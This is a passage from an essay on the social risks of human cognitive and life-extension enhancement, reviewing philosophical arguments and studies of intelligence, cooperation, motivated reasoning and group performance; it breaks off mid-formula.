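Enhancement could cause damage before anyone is enhanced. tsvibt suggests that a bitter dispute over whether to allow it could distract governments from other dangers and divide countries that have to cooperate on them. People who expected to be left behind might lose faith that their wishes would count. If one country pursued enhancement and refused to share it, its rivals might hurry to build AGI first. AI companies might hurry too, fearing that a cleverer generation would replace or restrain them. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions*, written by opponents of such changes, also lists conflict and discrimination among the risks.

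This mechanism requires less actual enhancement than any other. If a government announced a programme to raise the next generation's IQ by 30 points, its rivals could react within months, although the children would not be adults for about twenty years. The rivals could react even if the programme did not work, as long as they believed it might.

Supporters reply that enhancement spreads slowly and visibly, because it requires clinics, investment and a scientific literature. Other countries could therefore see it happening and negotiate, which is harder with a secret weapon. But politicians could also campaign against a public programme for twenty years before anyone can judge its results.

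### Advantages that cancel out

A positional good is one whose value depends on having more of it than other people. Height is a positional good for someone who wants to see over a crowd. Intelligence is partly positional, because it helps people win places and jobs that would otherwise go to someone else.

Suppose two families each have one child, and a university place worth 10 goes to the abler child. If the children are equally able, each has an even chance, which is worth 5. Each family can pay 3 to enhance its child. The table shows each family's expected result, with family A's first.

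| | B does not pay | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not pay** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **A pays** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever family B does, family A does better by paying. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B holds back, and 2 instead of nothing if B pays. The same is true for B, so both pay. Their children's chances are still even, but each family ends up with 2 instead of the 5 it would have had if both had held back. This is a collective action problem, like that of the trawlers.

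The result changes if able people also benefit those around them, for instance by discovering medicines or running a town well. Suppose each enhanced child brings benefits worth 2 to both families. If both families pay, each gets 6, compared with 5 if neither pays. They break even when each child's benefit to each family is 1.5. Such benefits are called network effects when each additional capable person makes the others better off.

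With spillovers of this size, competition for the university place helps, because it gives each family a selfish reason to pay for an enhancement that also benefits the other. If there were no place to win, a family that paid 3 would get back only 2 from its own child's enhancement, so it would not pay, even though both families would gain if both did.

The size of the spillovers from one person's ability to other people's incomes is uncertain. The economist Garett Jones and a colleague found that within a country, one extra IQ point goes with about 1 per cent more income, according to Quartz's *Having smart neighbors could mean a higher income for you*. Across countries, one extra point of average IQ goes with about 6 per cent more. Jones suspects that the difference comes partly from living among patient, cooperative people who work well in teams. These are only correlations, and prosperity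 may raise IQ. But if a fifth of the difference came from spillovers, a one-point rise across a whole country would raise a person's income by about 1 per cent through their own ability and about another 1 per cent through other people's.

Even a very small enhancement can start a race for position, since a competitive place may go to the applicant who scores one mark higher. Some families will not be able to afford even that, and their children will go without. The Hastings Center's *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to Genetically Enhance our Children* describes the fear of a "genobility", in which money and genes together increase inequality within a country or between countries. Families who gained from one enhancement could then pay for a stronger one.

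A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* expects a continuum rather than two castes. Some parents would only want to reduce the risk of disease, while others would want as much intelligence as they could get, and methods of different strengths would be in use at the same time. The commenter estimates that the genetic effects people can currently use account for only about a fifth of what determines IQ, so parents could shift a child's likely score but not determine it.

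That argument is much stronger for small gains than for large ones. Suppose scores in both groups have the usual standard deviation of 15. If the enhanced average is 6.5 points higher, about the gain from choosing among ten embryos, a random unenhanced person still outscores a random enhanced one 38 per cent of the time. If the gap is 30 points, this falls to 8 per cent. Two castes would therefore require a radical gain, or moderate gains that the same families accumulated over several generations.

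The same commenter guesses that strong genetic enhancement could eventually cost between $5,000 and $25,000, close to the price of IVF. Governments could fund open research and give parents vouchers without deciding which traits they choose. Wide access would prevent the worst inequality and, if tsvibt is right, help the majority restrain a reckless few. But it would not stop a purely positional race like the one in the table, where both families lose because both can afford to pay.

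### Each generation outdated by the next

In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers what would happen if enhancements kept improving about as fast as consumer electronics, so that the best available looked clumsy within five years and badly out of date within ten. People couldn't replace the genes their parents chose for them as embryos the way they replace a phone. Surgeons may also have to fit some brain implants in early childhood, while the brain is still adaptable, just as cochlear implants work best for children born deaf when fitted early.

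Sparrow suggests that people now spend perhaps 20 or 30 years at the peak of their abilities relative to others. In what he calls an enhanced rat race, that period would shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. After that, they would face a growing number of younger people with abilities they could never acquire, and would begin to lose their place in work and politics. Some people could end up worse off than if they had never been enhanced. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet, and whose implant fails after its manufacturer goes out of business.

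In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), Sparrow applies the argument to gene editing. Children conceived in 2035 would have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, but would fall behind those conceived in 2040. The date of a person's enhancement would become a new basis for social ranking, alongside class, sex and race.

Even if parents want only a healthier or cleverer child and are not chasing status, younger people with newer enhancements will still overtake that child. Sparrow sees this as another collective action problem, because each family has a reason to enhance although all of them might prefer that nobody could. He thinks a society could reasonably ban enhancements that people cannot update. Even where upgrading was possible, paying once for everyone's enhancement would not be enough, because the state would have to upgrade the whole population every few years.

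Sparrow stresses that the severity of the problem depends on how quickly enhancements improve. If each year's newborns averaged one IQ point more than the previous year's, a 45-year-old would be competing with 25-year-olds who were 20 points ahead on average. If the gain were 6.5 points every thirty years, the gap would be about 4 points, and many 45-year-olds could make up for it with experience. Sparrow accepts that people might tolerate going out of date if they could first compete for three or four decades.

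Schaefer argues in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019) that genetic enhancement cannot progress so fast. Nobody can tell whether editing many genes has raised a trait such as intelligence until the children have grown up, so it would take decades to show that the methods of 2035 were better than those of 2030. Trade-offs would also make it hard to rank people. For example, the edit that He Jiankui tried to make to protect twins against HIV may increase the danger from West Nile virus.

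This argument is convincing about how quickly abilities would improve, but employers and parents could act on predictions. Companies already sell embryo screening based on predicted scores, and people might see those born in a particular year as outdated because of a forecast that later proved wrong.

Savulescu, in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, asks why genes should be special, since computing and education also change quickly and hardly anyone wants to slow them down for that reason. Sparrow answers that people can retrain when their skills go out of date but cannot change the genes they were given as embryos. Savulescu also blames much of the predicted misery on envy, which he thinks education could reduce. Such education might ease the regret and shame Sparrow expects, but employers could still prefer younger applicants without envying or despising anyone.

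### A claim to higher moral status

Fukuyama thinks the belief that all people count equally rests on how little they differ, so enhancement could also weaken that belief. The philosophical question is about moral status, or how much a being counts morally in its own right compared with others. Most people think a person has a higher status than a sheep. The philosopher Allen Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. In his view, anyone who can reason about what to do and hold others to account is a person, and someone who reasons better is an enhanced person, not a higher kind of being.

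Agar (2012) replies in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that there could be another, higher threshold for moral status. A language school puts students with fairly different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves to the advanced one. In the same way, all existing people could be moral equals even though beings with far greater powers of reasoning, whom Agar calls post-persons, would have a higher status.

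Agar argues that ordinary people could not say what qualified someone for the higher status, because they would lack the powers of reasoning needed to understand it. He thinks they should therefore defer to the judgement of sincere enhanced beings, much as he accepts that 0.999 recurring equals 1 although it still seems absurd to him.

If post-persons did have a higher status, it might be right to sacrifice ordinary people for their benefit. Agar draws on the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who points out that even the protection people have now is not absolute. It could be right, for example, to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power station to save a town. McMahan thinks a being could have stronger protection, so that it would be wrong to sacrifice it even to save as many ordinary people as would justify sacrificing an ordinary person. Agar concludes that nobody has a duty to create beings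 whose needs would take precedence over everyone else's, and that it would be wrong to risk creating them.

Thomas Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but does not accept that creating them would be wrong. Agar's pessimism rests partly on how badly animals have fared alongside humans. Douglas points out that humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would do only what morality allows. Morality might require post-persons to compensate the people they harmed, and even without compensation, the value of post-persons' lives could outweigh the harm. Douglas imagines an observer deciding whether to add people to a world that has animals but no people. Many animals would be worse off, but it is not clear that adding people would be wrong.

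Agar's comparison with mathematics is also weak because mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999 recurring equals 1, and anyone patient enough can follow a proof, whereas post-persons would gain a great deal from the conclusion that they mattered more, and nobody else could check their reasoning. Courts and electorates are usually, and rightly, wary of self-serving claims that they can't check.

However, the claim would be politically dangerous even if it were false, because a rich and influential group might believe it and demand extra votes or priority in hospitals. On Agar's account, only radical enhancement would create this danger, because the higher threshold would lie beyond the whole range of present human ability. A 30-point rise in average IQ would mostly produce people like some who already exist.

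Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes avoiding a sharp division by enhancing people in moderate steps, about a generation apart. Each society would decide democratically whether to take each step and could stop at any point. If almost everyone took part, nobody would live alongside people with vastly greater abilities. But a group that refused every step, as the Amish refuse much modern technology, would fall further behind each time, so five steps of 10 points would leave it 50 points behind.

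Brennan accepts this because people have never waited for everyone's consent before adopting an important technology. Brennan would let people who changed their minds catch up in one large step. Those who never wanted to catch up would have to rely on equal rights that the majority might no longer see a reason for.

### Longer lives and slower turnover

Much longer lives would strain institutions even if nobody became more intelligent, as Fukuyama's example of the career ladder suggests. In a body whose members serve for life, the average time between openings is the average tenure divided by the number of seats. With nine seats, as on the US Supreme Court, and an average tenure of 27 years, a seat opens every 3 years on average. If the average tenure rose to 81 years, a seat would open every 9 years.

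A president who served for four years would then fill 0.4 seats on average instead of 1.3. If openings came at random, the chance of having none to fill would rise from 26 to 64 per cent. If all the sitting judges began a treatment that slowed ageing, hardly any might leave in the first decades. Staggered 18-year terms would solve the problem, because one of the nine seats would open every two years however long people lived. A modest extension of life would do little harm, since a 10 per cent longer tenure would mean an opening every 3.3 years.

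Pensions would need a larger change. If people work from 25 to 65 and die at 80, in a population of constant size, there are about 2.7 workers for each pensioner. If they lived to 160, the figure Savulescu uses, and still retired at 65, there would be only 0.4. To restore the original ratio, they would have to retire at about 123. That could be fair if most of the extra years were healthy, but it would break a promise to people who had planned their lives around retiring at 65.

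Longer lives could also entrench rulers. Francisco Franco governed Spain until he died in 1975, aged 82, and the country held free elections in 1977. Had he lived to 160, he could have stayed in power until the 2050s. Death is the one limit on time in office that no ruler has been able to abolish, although some rulers lose power earlier and some dictatorships, such as North Korea's, survive a ruler's death. New moral views also spread partly because younger generations replace older ones, so a society of very long-lived people might change its values more slowly while its technology changed faster.

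Savulescu thinks the case for extending life from 80 years to 160 is the same as the case for the earlier rise from about 50 to 80. Nobody now wishes that societies had prevented that rise to avoid the disruption. He writes that he would be furious if someone had denied him 80 good years because people born later could have had even more. If longer lives cause problems, he prefers well-chosen policies to a ban.

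His comparison is persuasive about the value of the extra years but less persuasive about institutions. Much of the earlier rise in life expectancy came from fewer deaths in childhood, which hardly affected how long a judge appointed at 50 stayed in office. Doubling the length of adult life would affect every position that people hold until they die.

The method of life extension would affect how much time legislators had to prepare. If only embryo editing could extend life, the first people to benefit would not reach old age for about eighty years, and parliaments could rewrite the rules on tenure and pensions long before then. A drug that slowed ageing in adults would give legislators far less time. Sitting judges and rulers could start taking it at once, and some of them could block any reform that limited their own time in office.

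## What studies show about intelligence, cooperation and judgement

Advocates of enhancement tend to assume that more capable people would work together better and judge evidence more soundly. Critics suspect that enhanced people would use their extra ability mostly for themselves or their own side. Economists and psychologists have tested both ideas on people who already differ in intelligence. More intelligent people cooperate more, at least when they will meet the same partner again and gain from cooperating. They also interpret figures more accurately, but they seem to favour their own side about as much as everyone else.

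### Cooperation in repeated games

The example of ten countries sharing a fishing ground treated each decision as if it stood alone, so a cleverer minister had no more reason than anyone else to keep a trawler in port. But people who expect to deal with each other again can reward good behaviour and punish bad, and it takes some foresight to do so.

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested whether intelligence helps people cooperate. Its main game was the prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 48 points, and if both defect, each earns 25. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player 12. In a single round, defecting always earns more. But after each round there was a 75 per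 cent chance that the same pair would play again, so pairs played four rounds on average. A player who defected on a cooperative partner gained 2 points immediately, but lost 23 points in every later round if the partner then stopped cooperating.

In all, 792 students at the University of Warwick took part in the different versions of the experiment. On the first day they took Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns. They came back two days later. In the main version, the researchers put higher scorers in some sessions and lower scorers in others, without telling them why. Everyone then played one repeated game after another for 45 minutes, with a new partner for each game.

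For about the first twenty rounds, the two groups' cooperation rates did not differ significantly. The higher scorers eventually cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while the lower scorers stayed at about 40 per cent.

Proto and colleagues trace much of the gap to errors in carrying out a strategy. Lower scorers were more likely to defect straight after a round in which both players had cooperated, giving up a profitable arrangement for 2 extra points. Psychologists call this kind of lapse goal neglect, because the person can state the rule but fails to apply it. Only about one choice in forty across all the players in these longer games was an error of this sort, but even small differences in error rates can greatly affect cooperation over several rounds. If each player slips 1 per cent of the time, a pair that starts a four-round game by cooperating has a 94 per cent chance of still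 cooperating in the last round. If each slips 5 per cent of the time, the chance is 74 per cent. People who have just lost a good partner may also start the next game more warily.

Other versions of the experiment support this explanation. In a stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by breaking an agreement, both groups soon cooperated and kept cooperating. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one session of higher scorers. Opening with cooperation is risky, because a player whose partner always defects ends up with 13 points fewer than if they had defected too. With an average of four rounds, the risk is worth taking if at least 16 per cent of partners will cooperate in return, but with an average of two rounds the threshold rises to 38 per cent.

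So intelligence did not make people kinder. The two groups gave similar answers when researchers asked whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. The more intelligent players were better at serving their own interests, and in the longer games this meant cooperating. Agreeableness, a personality trait that covers trust and concern for others, did make people more cooperative at first. Groups that scored high on it began about 10 percentage points more cooperative than low scorers, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the end.

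### When abler and less able people mix

Sorting people by test score is artificial, so Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos ran a second experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg, half of whom played in sorted groups and half in mixed ones (*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, 2022). In the first twenty games, groups of lower scorers cooperated about 22 percentage points less than mixed groups, and groups of higher scorers about 10 points more. After that, the mixed groups caught up with the higher scorers. Players earned more on average in mixed groups than in sorted ones, because the lower scorers learned to cooperate from the higher scorers.

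The more able players earned less early on because of this. They also became harsher in mixed groups, where they were less likely to resume cooperating after a partner defected. This makes sense if they faced more accidental defections and could not tell them from attempts to cheat.

*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew one another's intelligence scores. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners were less able. If only some people were enhanced, the others could benefit from mixing with them. But employers, schools and neighbours might often know or guess who had been enhanced, and the experiment suggests that this knowledge alone could reduce trust.

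The results apply to some treaties better than others. Countries that share a fishing ground deal with each other repeatedly, so more intelligent negotiators might keep to agreements more reliably. But the experiments tested pairs, and in a group of ten it is hard to punish one cheat without also hurting the eight who kept their word. Cooperation on climate change is harder still, because many of the people it will harm are not yet born and can never retaliate. In such cases the experiments give no reason to expect intelligence alone to produce restraint, so Persson and Savulescu's doubts about it remain reasonable.

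### Reading figures on a political question

Even people who are willing to cooperate have to agree on which policies work. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked whether being good with numbers protects people from political bias. They tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults and then showed each of them the results of one invented study. In some versions, the study concerned cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* uses the same kind of problem, with these figures:

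| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control in the table and 84 per cent of those without it, so the cities with gun control did better. Looking only at the number of cities where crime rose, 223 with gun control and 107 without, can make it seem that gun control made things worse, because the table contains more than twice as many cities with gun control.

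Kahan and colleagues also swapped the column headings so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. Two other versions presented the same numbers as results from a skin cream trial, in which rashes got better or worse. Because skin cream is not a political topic, those versions measured skill alone.

Fifty-nine per cent of people got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, people's politics made no difference, and three-quarters of those in the top tenth for numeracy answered correctly. In the gun version, only 57 per cent of the top tenth did, and the mistakes followed party lines. Kahan and colleagues estimated that among people with low numeracy, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points.

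They attribute this to differences in when people bother to calculate. A quick reading of the table gives the wrong answer. A numerate person who likes that answer stops there, while one who dislikes it checks the percentages and finds the mistake. A less numerate person may dislike the answer just as much but not see what is wrong with it.

Kahan and colleagues add that this behaviour can be sensible for the individual. One voter's opinion about guns has almost no effect on policy, but a voter who holds the wrong opinion can lose friends, trust and even work. If everyone reasons this way, the public cannot agree on facts that matter to all of them. This is another collective action problem, and on this account more capable people would be better at the reasoning that causes it.

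### Trouble with replication

The claim that numeracy widens the partisan gap has not held up well. The original estimate of a 20-point difference between the two gaps was imprecise, with a margin of error of 16 points either way. A footnote in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four later papers, from 2020 to 2022, that did not find such effects.

There was some dispute about what counted as a fair test. A guest post on the blog of the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), with which Kahan is associated, examined whether an early failed replication by Ballarini and Sloman was convincing, given that they had been testing a way to reduce bias.

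Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) ran a much stronger test in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, using a large random sample of Americans and five contentious issues. People were again more accurate when the figures suited their politics, even after allowing for what they already believed. But more numerate people were more accurate whether or not the figures suited their politics.

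Even the basic partisan effect does not appear on every topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people worked through similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all four topics.

Kahan's theory therefore gives critics of enhancement less support than it first seemed to. There is no good evidence that better reasoning makes people more partisan, and little evidence that it makes them less so.

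### Favouring one's own side

Myside bias is the habit of weighing evidence, thinking up arguments and testing ideas in ways that favour what one already believes. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich describes an experiment he ran with Richard West. They told some Americans about a German car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles and asked whether the United States should ban it, and about 78 per cent said yes. When they asked other Americans whether Germany should ban an equally dangerous American car, only about 51 per cent said yes.

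In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed work with many different tests of this kind and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence.

Intelligence helps people avoid some thinking errors but not others. In seven studies reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found that many well-known biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These included the sunk-cost effect, which is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it, and framing effects, where people change their minds when the same facts are worded differently. But in a further experiment, people with higher cognitive ability were less likely to make certain mistakes. One was denominator neglect, such as preferring 9 winning tickets in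 100 to 1 in 10. Another was probability matching, which means guessing each outcome as often as it occurs. If a light is red 70 per cent of the time, someone who guesses red 70 per cent of the time will be right 58 per cent of the time, while someone who always guesses red will be right 70 per cent of the time.

The results probably differ because the lottery question looks like a problem to solve, while the question about a dangerous foreign car looks like a request for an opinion and doesn't prompt people to imagine the nationalities reversed. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* notes that many classic biases are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a question. People usually see only one version outside the laboratory, too.

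There are two reasons to be careful here. Many of the participants were university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population, and this narrower range makes correlations with intelligence look weaker. Rational thinking as a whole also overlaps with intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* that people who do well on tests of reasoning with new problems also tend to do well on tests of rationality.

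Abler people can also be more accurate without being less biased. Suppose that less able people read a table correctly 55 per cent of the time when the result suits their views and 40 per cent when it does not, while abler people manage 75 and 60 per cent. The bias is 15 points in both groups, but the abler group is right more often in both cases. This invented example fits both Stanovich's findings and those of Stagnaro and colleagues. If enhancement worked the same way, voters on each side would understand the evidence better and still disagree about as much.

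Yudkowsky and Soares hope that, under the plan to have enhanced researchers work on AI alignment, those researchers would notice when they were rationalising. Within the present range of intelligence, smarter people are little better at this, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume either that the ability appears at some higher level or that it can be selected for separately.

### What makes a group perform well

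Governments, laboratories and courts mostly work through groups, so it matters whether cleverer members make a cleverer group. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 40 groups of three people five tasks, including brainstorming, pattern puzzles and planning a shopping trip. In a second study, they gave ten tasks to 152 groups of two to five people. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as individuals do on the parts of an IQ test. In both studies a single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for a little over 40 per cent of the variation in scores.

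The factor correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence, at 0.19 in the first study and 0.15 in the second, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, shared the talking evenly and included more women. Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found that skill at reading emotions mattered just as much in groups that met only online.

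In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor. The way a group worked together was the best predictor of its collective intelligence and mattered about twice as much as its members' individual skill.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 sets of groups and found that Woolley and her associates had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. In one of these, Bates and Gupta (2017) found that members' IQs accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking and the number of women made no difference. *High-performing teams* likewise reports no significant link with turn-taking, skill at reading emotions or the share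 of women, though groups with more conscientious members did somewhat better.

However, Rowe and colleagues' own figures do not show that individual ability predicts group performance better than the collective factor does. On separate tasks, such as playing draughts against a computer or designing a building, the collective factor correlated with performance at 0.26 and members' average IQ at only 0.06. Earlier reviews, which covered many more groups, had put the correlation for average IQ at about 0.28. By these estimates, each measure explains less than a tenth of the variation in performance between groups, and most of the newer studies were too small to settle which is the better predictor.

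Raising everyone's ability might improve committees and research teams only slightly, unless they also learned to work together better. But the evidence for this comes mainly from small groups of strangers doing short tasks. A team trying to prove a theorem may depend much more on its most able member.

### A century of rising test scores

Average IQ scores in industrial countries rose through much of the twentieth century, a pattern known as the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries and estimated the rise at 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013. Test publishers periodically reset the average to 100, which hides the rise.

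At that pace, scores rise by about 30 points in a century, as much as in tsvibt's strong amplification. The rise did not cause societies to collapse, which looks like good evidence that institutions can cope with much more capable people.

The rise in IQ scores over the past century is weaker evidence about the effects of greater intelligence than it seems, because people probably did not become that much more intelligent. Taken literally, the scores would mean that the average person a century ago had an IQ of about 70 by today's standards, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. That is hard to believe of people who ran railways and parliaments. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles such as Raven's matrices and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. Longer schooling, practice with abstract categories, and better food and health probably explain a good part of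 them.

Flynn doubted that the rise in IQ scores fully reflected a rise in intelligence. Young Dutch men called up for military service in 1982 scored about 20 points higher than those called up in 1952. If intelligence had risen that much, the share above 145 on the old scale would have grown from about one in 740 to one in 21. Flynn looked for signs of the cultural renaissance that so many gifted people should have produced, and found none.

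The rise was also slow. At 3 points a decade, children scored about 9 points higher than parents thirty years older. Schools, employers and courts had time to adapt, and many changed a great deal. Secondary education became normal, and office work replaced much farm and factory work. An enhancement that raised scores by 30 points in one generation would make the gap between parents and children more than three times as wide.

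The century's history does not show whether the rise in scores was good for government either. Smallpox was eradicated and the vote spread, but there were also two world wars, and nuclear weapons were invented. Nobody can rerun the century without the rise to see which of these would still have happened.

The rise in test scores known as the Flynn effect has since stopped or reversed in several countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied the scores of more than 700,000 Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. The same pattern appeared among brothers, so changes in which families had more children cannot be the main cause. Something in the environment drove scores both up and down, so the Flynn effect is weak evidence of what genetic changes would do.

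### Following exceptionally able children

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth comes closest to showing what happens at the top of the intelligence range. The psychologist Julian Stanley started it in 1971 by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance test meant for students about five years older. The project has since followed more than 5,000 people.

David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell (2014) reported on 1,650 people about forty years after they were identified as being in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning. Together they had published 85 books and more than 7,500 academic articles and obtained 681 patents. About 4 per cent had tenure at a major research university. In 2013, the same researchers reported on 320 people from the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. By age 38, 44 per cent had doctorates, compared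 with about 2 per cent of Americans in general.

Among people in the top 1 per cent of cognitive ability, those in the highest quarter went on to earn more doctorates and patents than those in the lowest quarter. This counts against the common idea that extra intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120, and supports the claim that more exceptional people would produce more ideas.

The study is also mildly reassuring about institutions, since most of these children grew up to work in ordinary universities, firms and hospitals. But it measured careers much more than conduct. It does not show whether its members were more honest or even-handed than other people, or better at seeing which problems matter most, an ability some critics think humanity really lacks. It also followed a few exceptional people rather than a society in which one adult in six is like them. Some of the prizes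 they won, such as tenured posts, were positional, meaning that one person's gain was another's loss.

### Beyond the present range

All these findings concern differences that already exist between people. In the Heidelberg experiment, the lower group had IQs between 76 and 106 and the higher group between 102 and 127, so the midpoints of the two ranges were about 24 points apart. Such studies are a reasonable guide to the effects of the 5 to 7 points that embryo selection might offer, but not to the effects of a sudden gain of 30 to 50 points.

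A gain of 30 points would take someone with an IQ of 100 to a level many people have already reached, but those people had their whole lives to get used to it, among others who were used to them. A gain of 50 points would take someone from 145 to 195. On the bell curve, about one person in 8 billion scores that high, so the score would mean little, because there is hardly anyone to study and no way to calibrate a test.

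Extending present trends could overstate or understate the effects of enhancement. The more able players at Warwick already cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so even a huge increase in ability could add only 10 or 20 percentage points in that game. In harder settings, such as an agreement among many countries, people who almost never made mistakes might achieve much more than anyone does now. When more and less able players mixed at Warwick, their earnings drew closer over time, and Proto and colleagues saw no sign that the more able players were exploiting the others. That might change if one side could predict the other's moves much better than it can now.

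Better experiments on living people cannot close this gap in the evidence, because nobody has the abilities in question. Raising ability in small steps would provide some of that evidence, but only about twenty years after each step.

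## Greater ability in the hands of the reckless or malicious

Studies of intelligence and cooperation measure average behavior, but a few people, or even one, could cause a catastrophe. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) defend their 2008 argument that raising intelligence adds to a grave danger unless people's motives also improve. This would be true even if enhanced people were no worse than others, as long as a large population included a few dangerous people whose power kept growing.

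### The argument in five steps

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions of people.
3. Among billions of people, some will want to do so.
4. Faster scientific progress is therefore in one respect a change for the worse.
5. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so add to the danger, until people's motives improve.

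These steps rest on a mismatch between moral feelings that evolved for life in small groups and tools that can now affect the whole world. A few states gained the power to destroy the world in the mid-twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu think that perhaps millions of people will gain it in this century, through new weapons, artificial intelligence or attacks on computer systems.

The words "in one respect" limit the conclusion. Science also cures diseases and feeds people, and the five steps do not show whether those benefits outweigh the danger.

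### Why harm is easier

Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many, because they would have to come across people in danger and be able to remove the danger. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) distinguish two sides of this asymmetry: a person can usually do more harm than good, and there are usually more ways to do a given amount of harm than to do an equal amount of good.

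Persson and Savulescu explain this by the way complex systems work, comparing a life to a house of cards. A body stays alive only while many conditions hold at once, such as a beating heart and enough oxygen. A killer needs to remove only one of them, but keeping the body alive requires maintaining them all.

Redundancy weakens this argument. Suppose a town's water supply depends on 100 parts, each of which works 99 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all 100 work at once only 37 per cent of the time. If every part has an equally reliable spare, the figure rises to 99 per cent. A person has only one heart, but humanity has billions of members spread across continents, so the ease of killing a pedestrian does not show that the species is easy to wipe out. The argument therefore depends on its second step, that science is producing weapons powerful enough to overcome this redundancy.

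Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, rejected as absurd the claim that doing great harm is easier than doing great good. He mentioned a man who had foiled a terrorist attack, and argued that a vaccine that ends a disease for good can save more lives than the disease ever took. Persson and Savulescu reply that they never denied that people can do great good, only that it is as easy as doing great harm. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Eradicating it took sophisticated medical research and then a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country, while spreading a disease takes less knowledge and less time.

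They also accept that people in rich countries can save hundreds of lives by giving to effective charities, but only because the world is so unequal and other people have already built the charities. A fair comparison, they say, would require imagining a world with equally efficient agencies for doing harm and no laws or security checks to restrain pilots, doctors and cooks.

This reply shows that the asymmetry depends partly on institutions. Charities let people save lives cheaply, and laws punish killing. Better institutions might therefore shrink the asymmetry without changing anyone's motives.

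tsvibt starts from much the same asymmetry and concludes that extra understanding should make good outcomes more likely, but his argument is strongest when people are already close to being able to cause a disaster. States with nuclear arsenals reached that point long ago, so greater ability might mainly help them avoid using their weapons. Most individuals are far from that point, and greater ability could enable them to cause a disaster long before it led to a remedy.

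### Ultimate harm

The worst possibility is what Persson and Savulescu call ultimate harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. They think nobody could do an equal amount of good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. Harris answered that if one person can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, another can save it just as quickly by killing that person. Persson and Savulescu replied that this would remove only one threat, since somebody else might try the next day or an asteroid might strike.

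They apply the same reasoning to a single life. Someone who kills a woman of 20 takes away all the good years she would have had, but someone who saves her from drowning cannot claim credit for all those years, because her survival through them also depends on food, medicine and much else.

This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of a benefit, which is an action that leaves someone better off than they would have been without it. If the woman would have drowned at 20 and instead lives to 80, her rescuer has given her 60 years, as many as a killer would have taken. By the same measure, stopping the only attempt anyone would ever make to destroy the world would do as much good as the attempt would have done harm. The practical difference remains, though, because a destroyer needs only one success, so defenders must stop every attempt.

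### How the danger grows with access

Suppose that *n* people are able to cause a catastrophe and that each has a chance *p* of doing so in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − *p*. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the yearly risk is:

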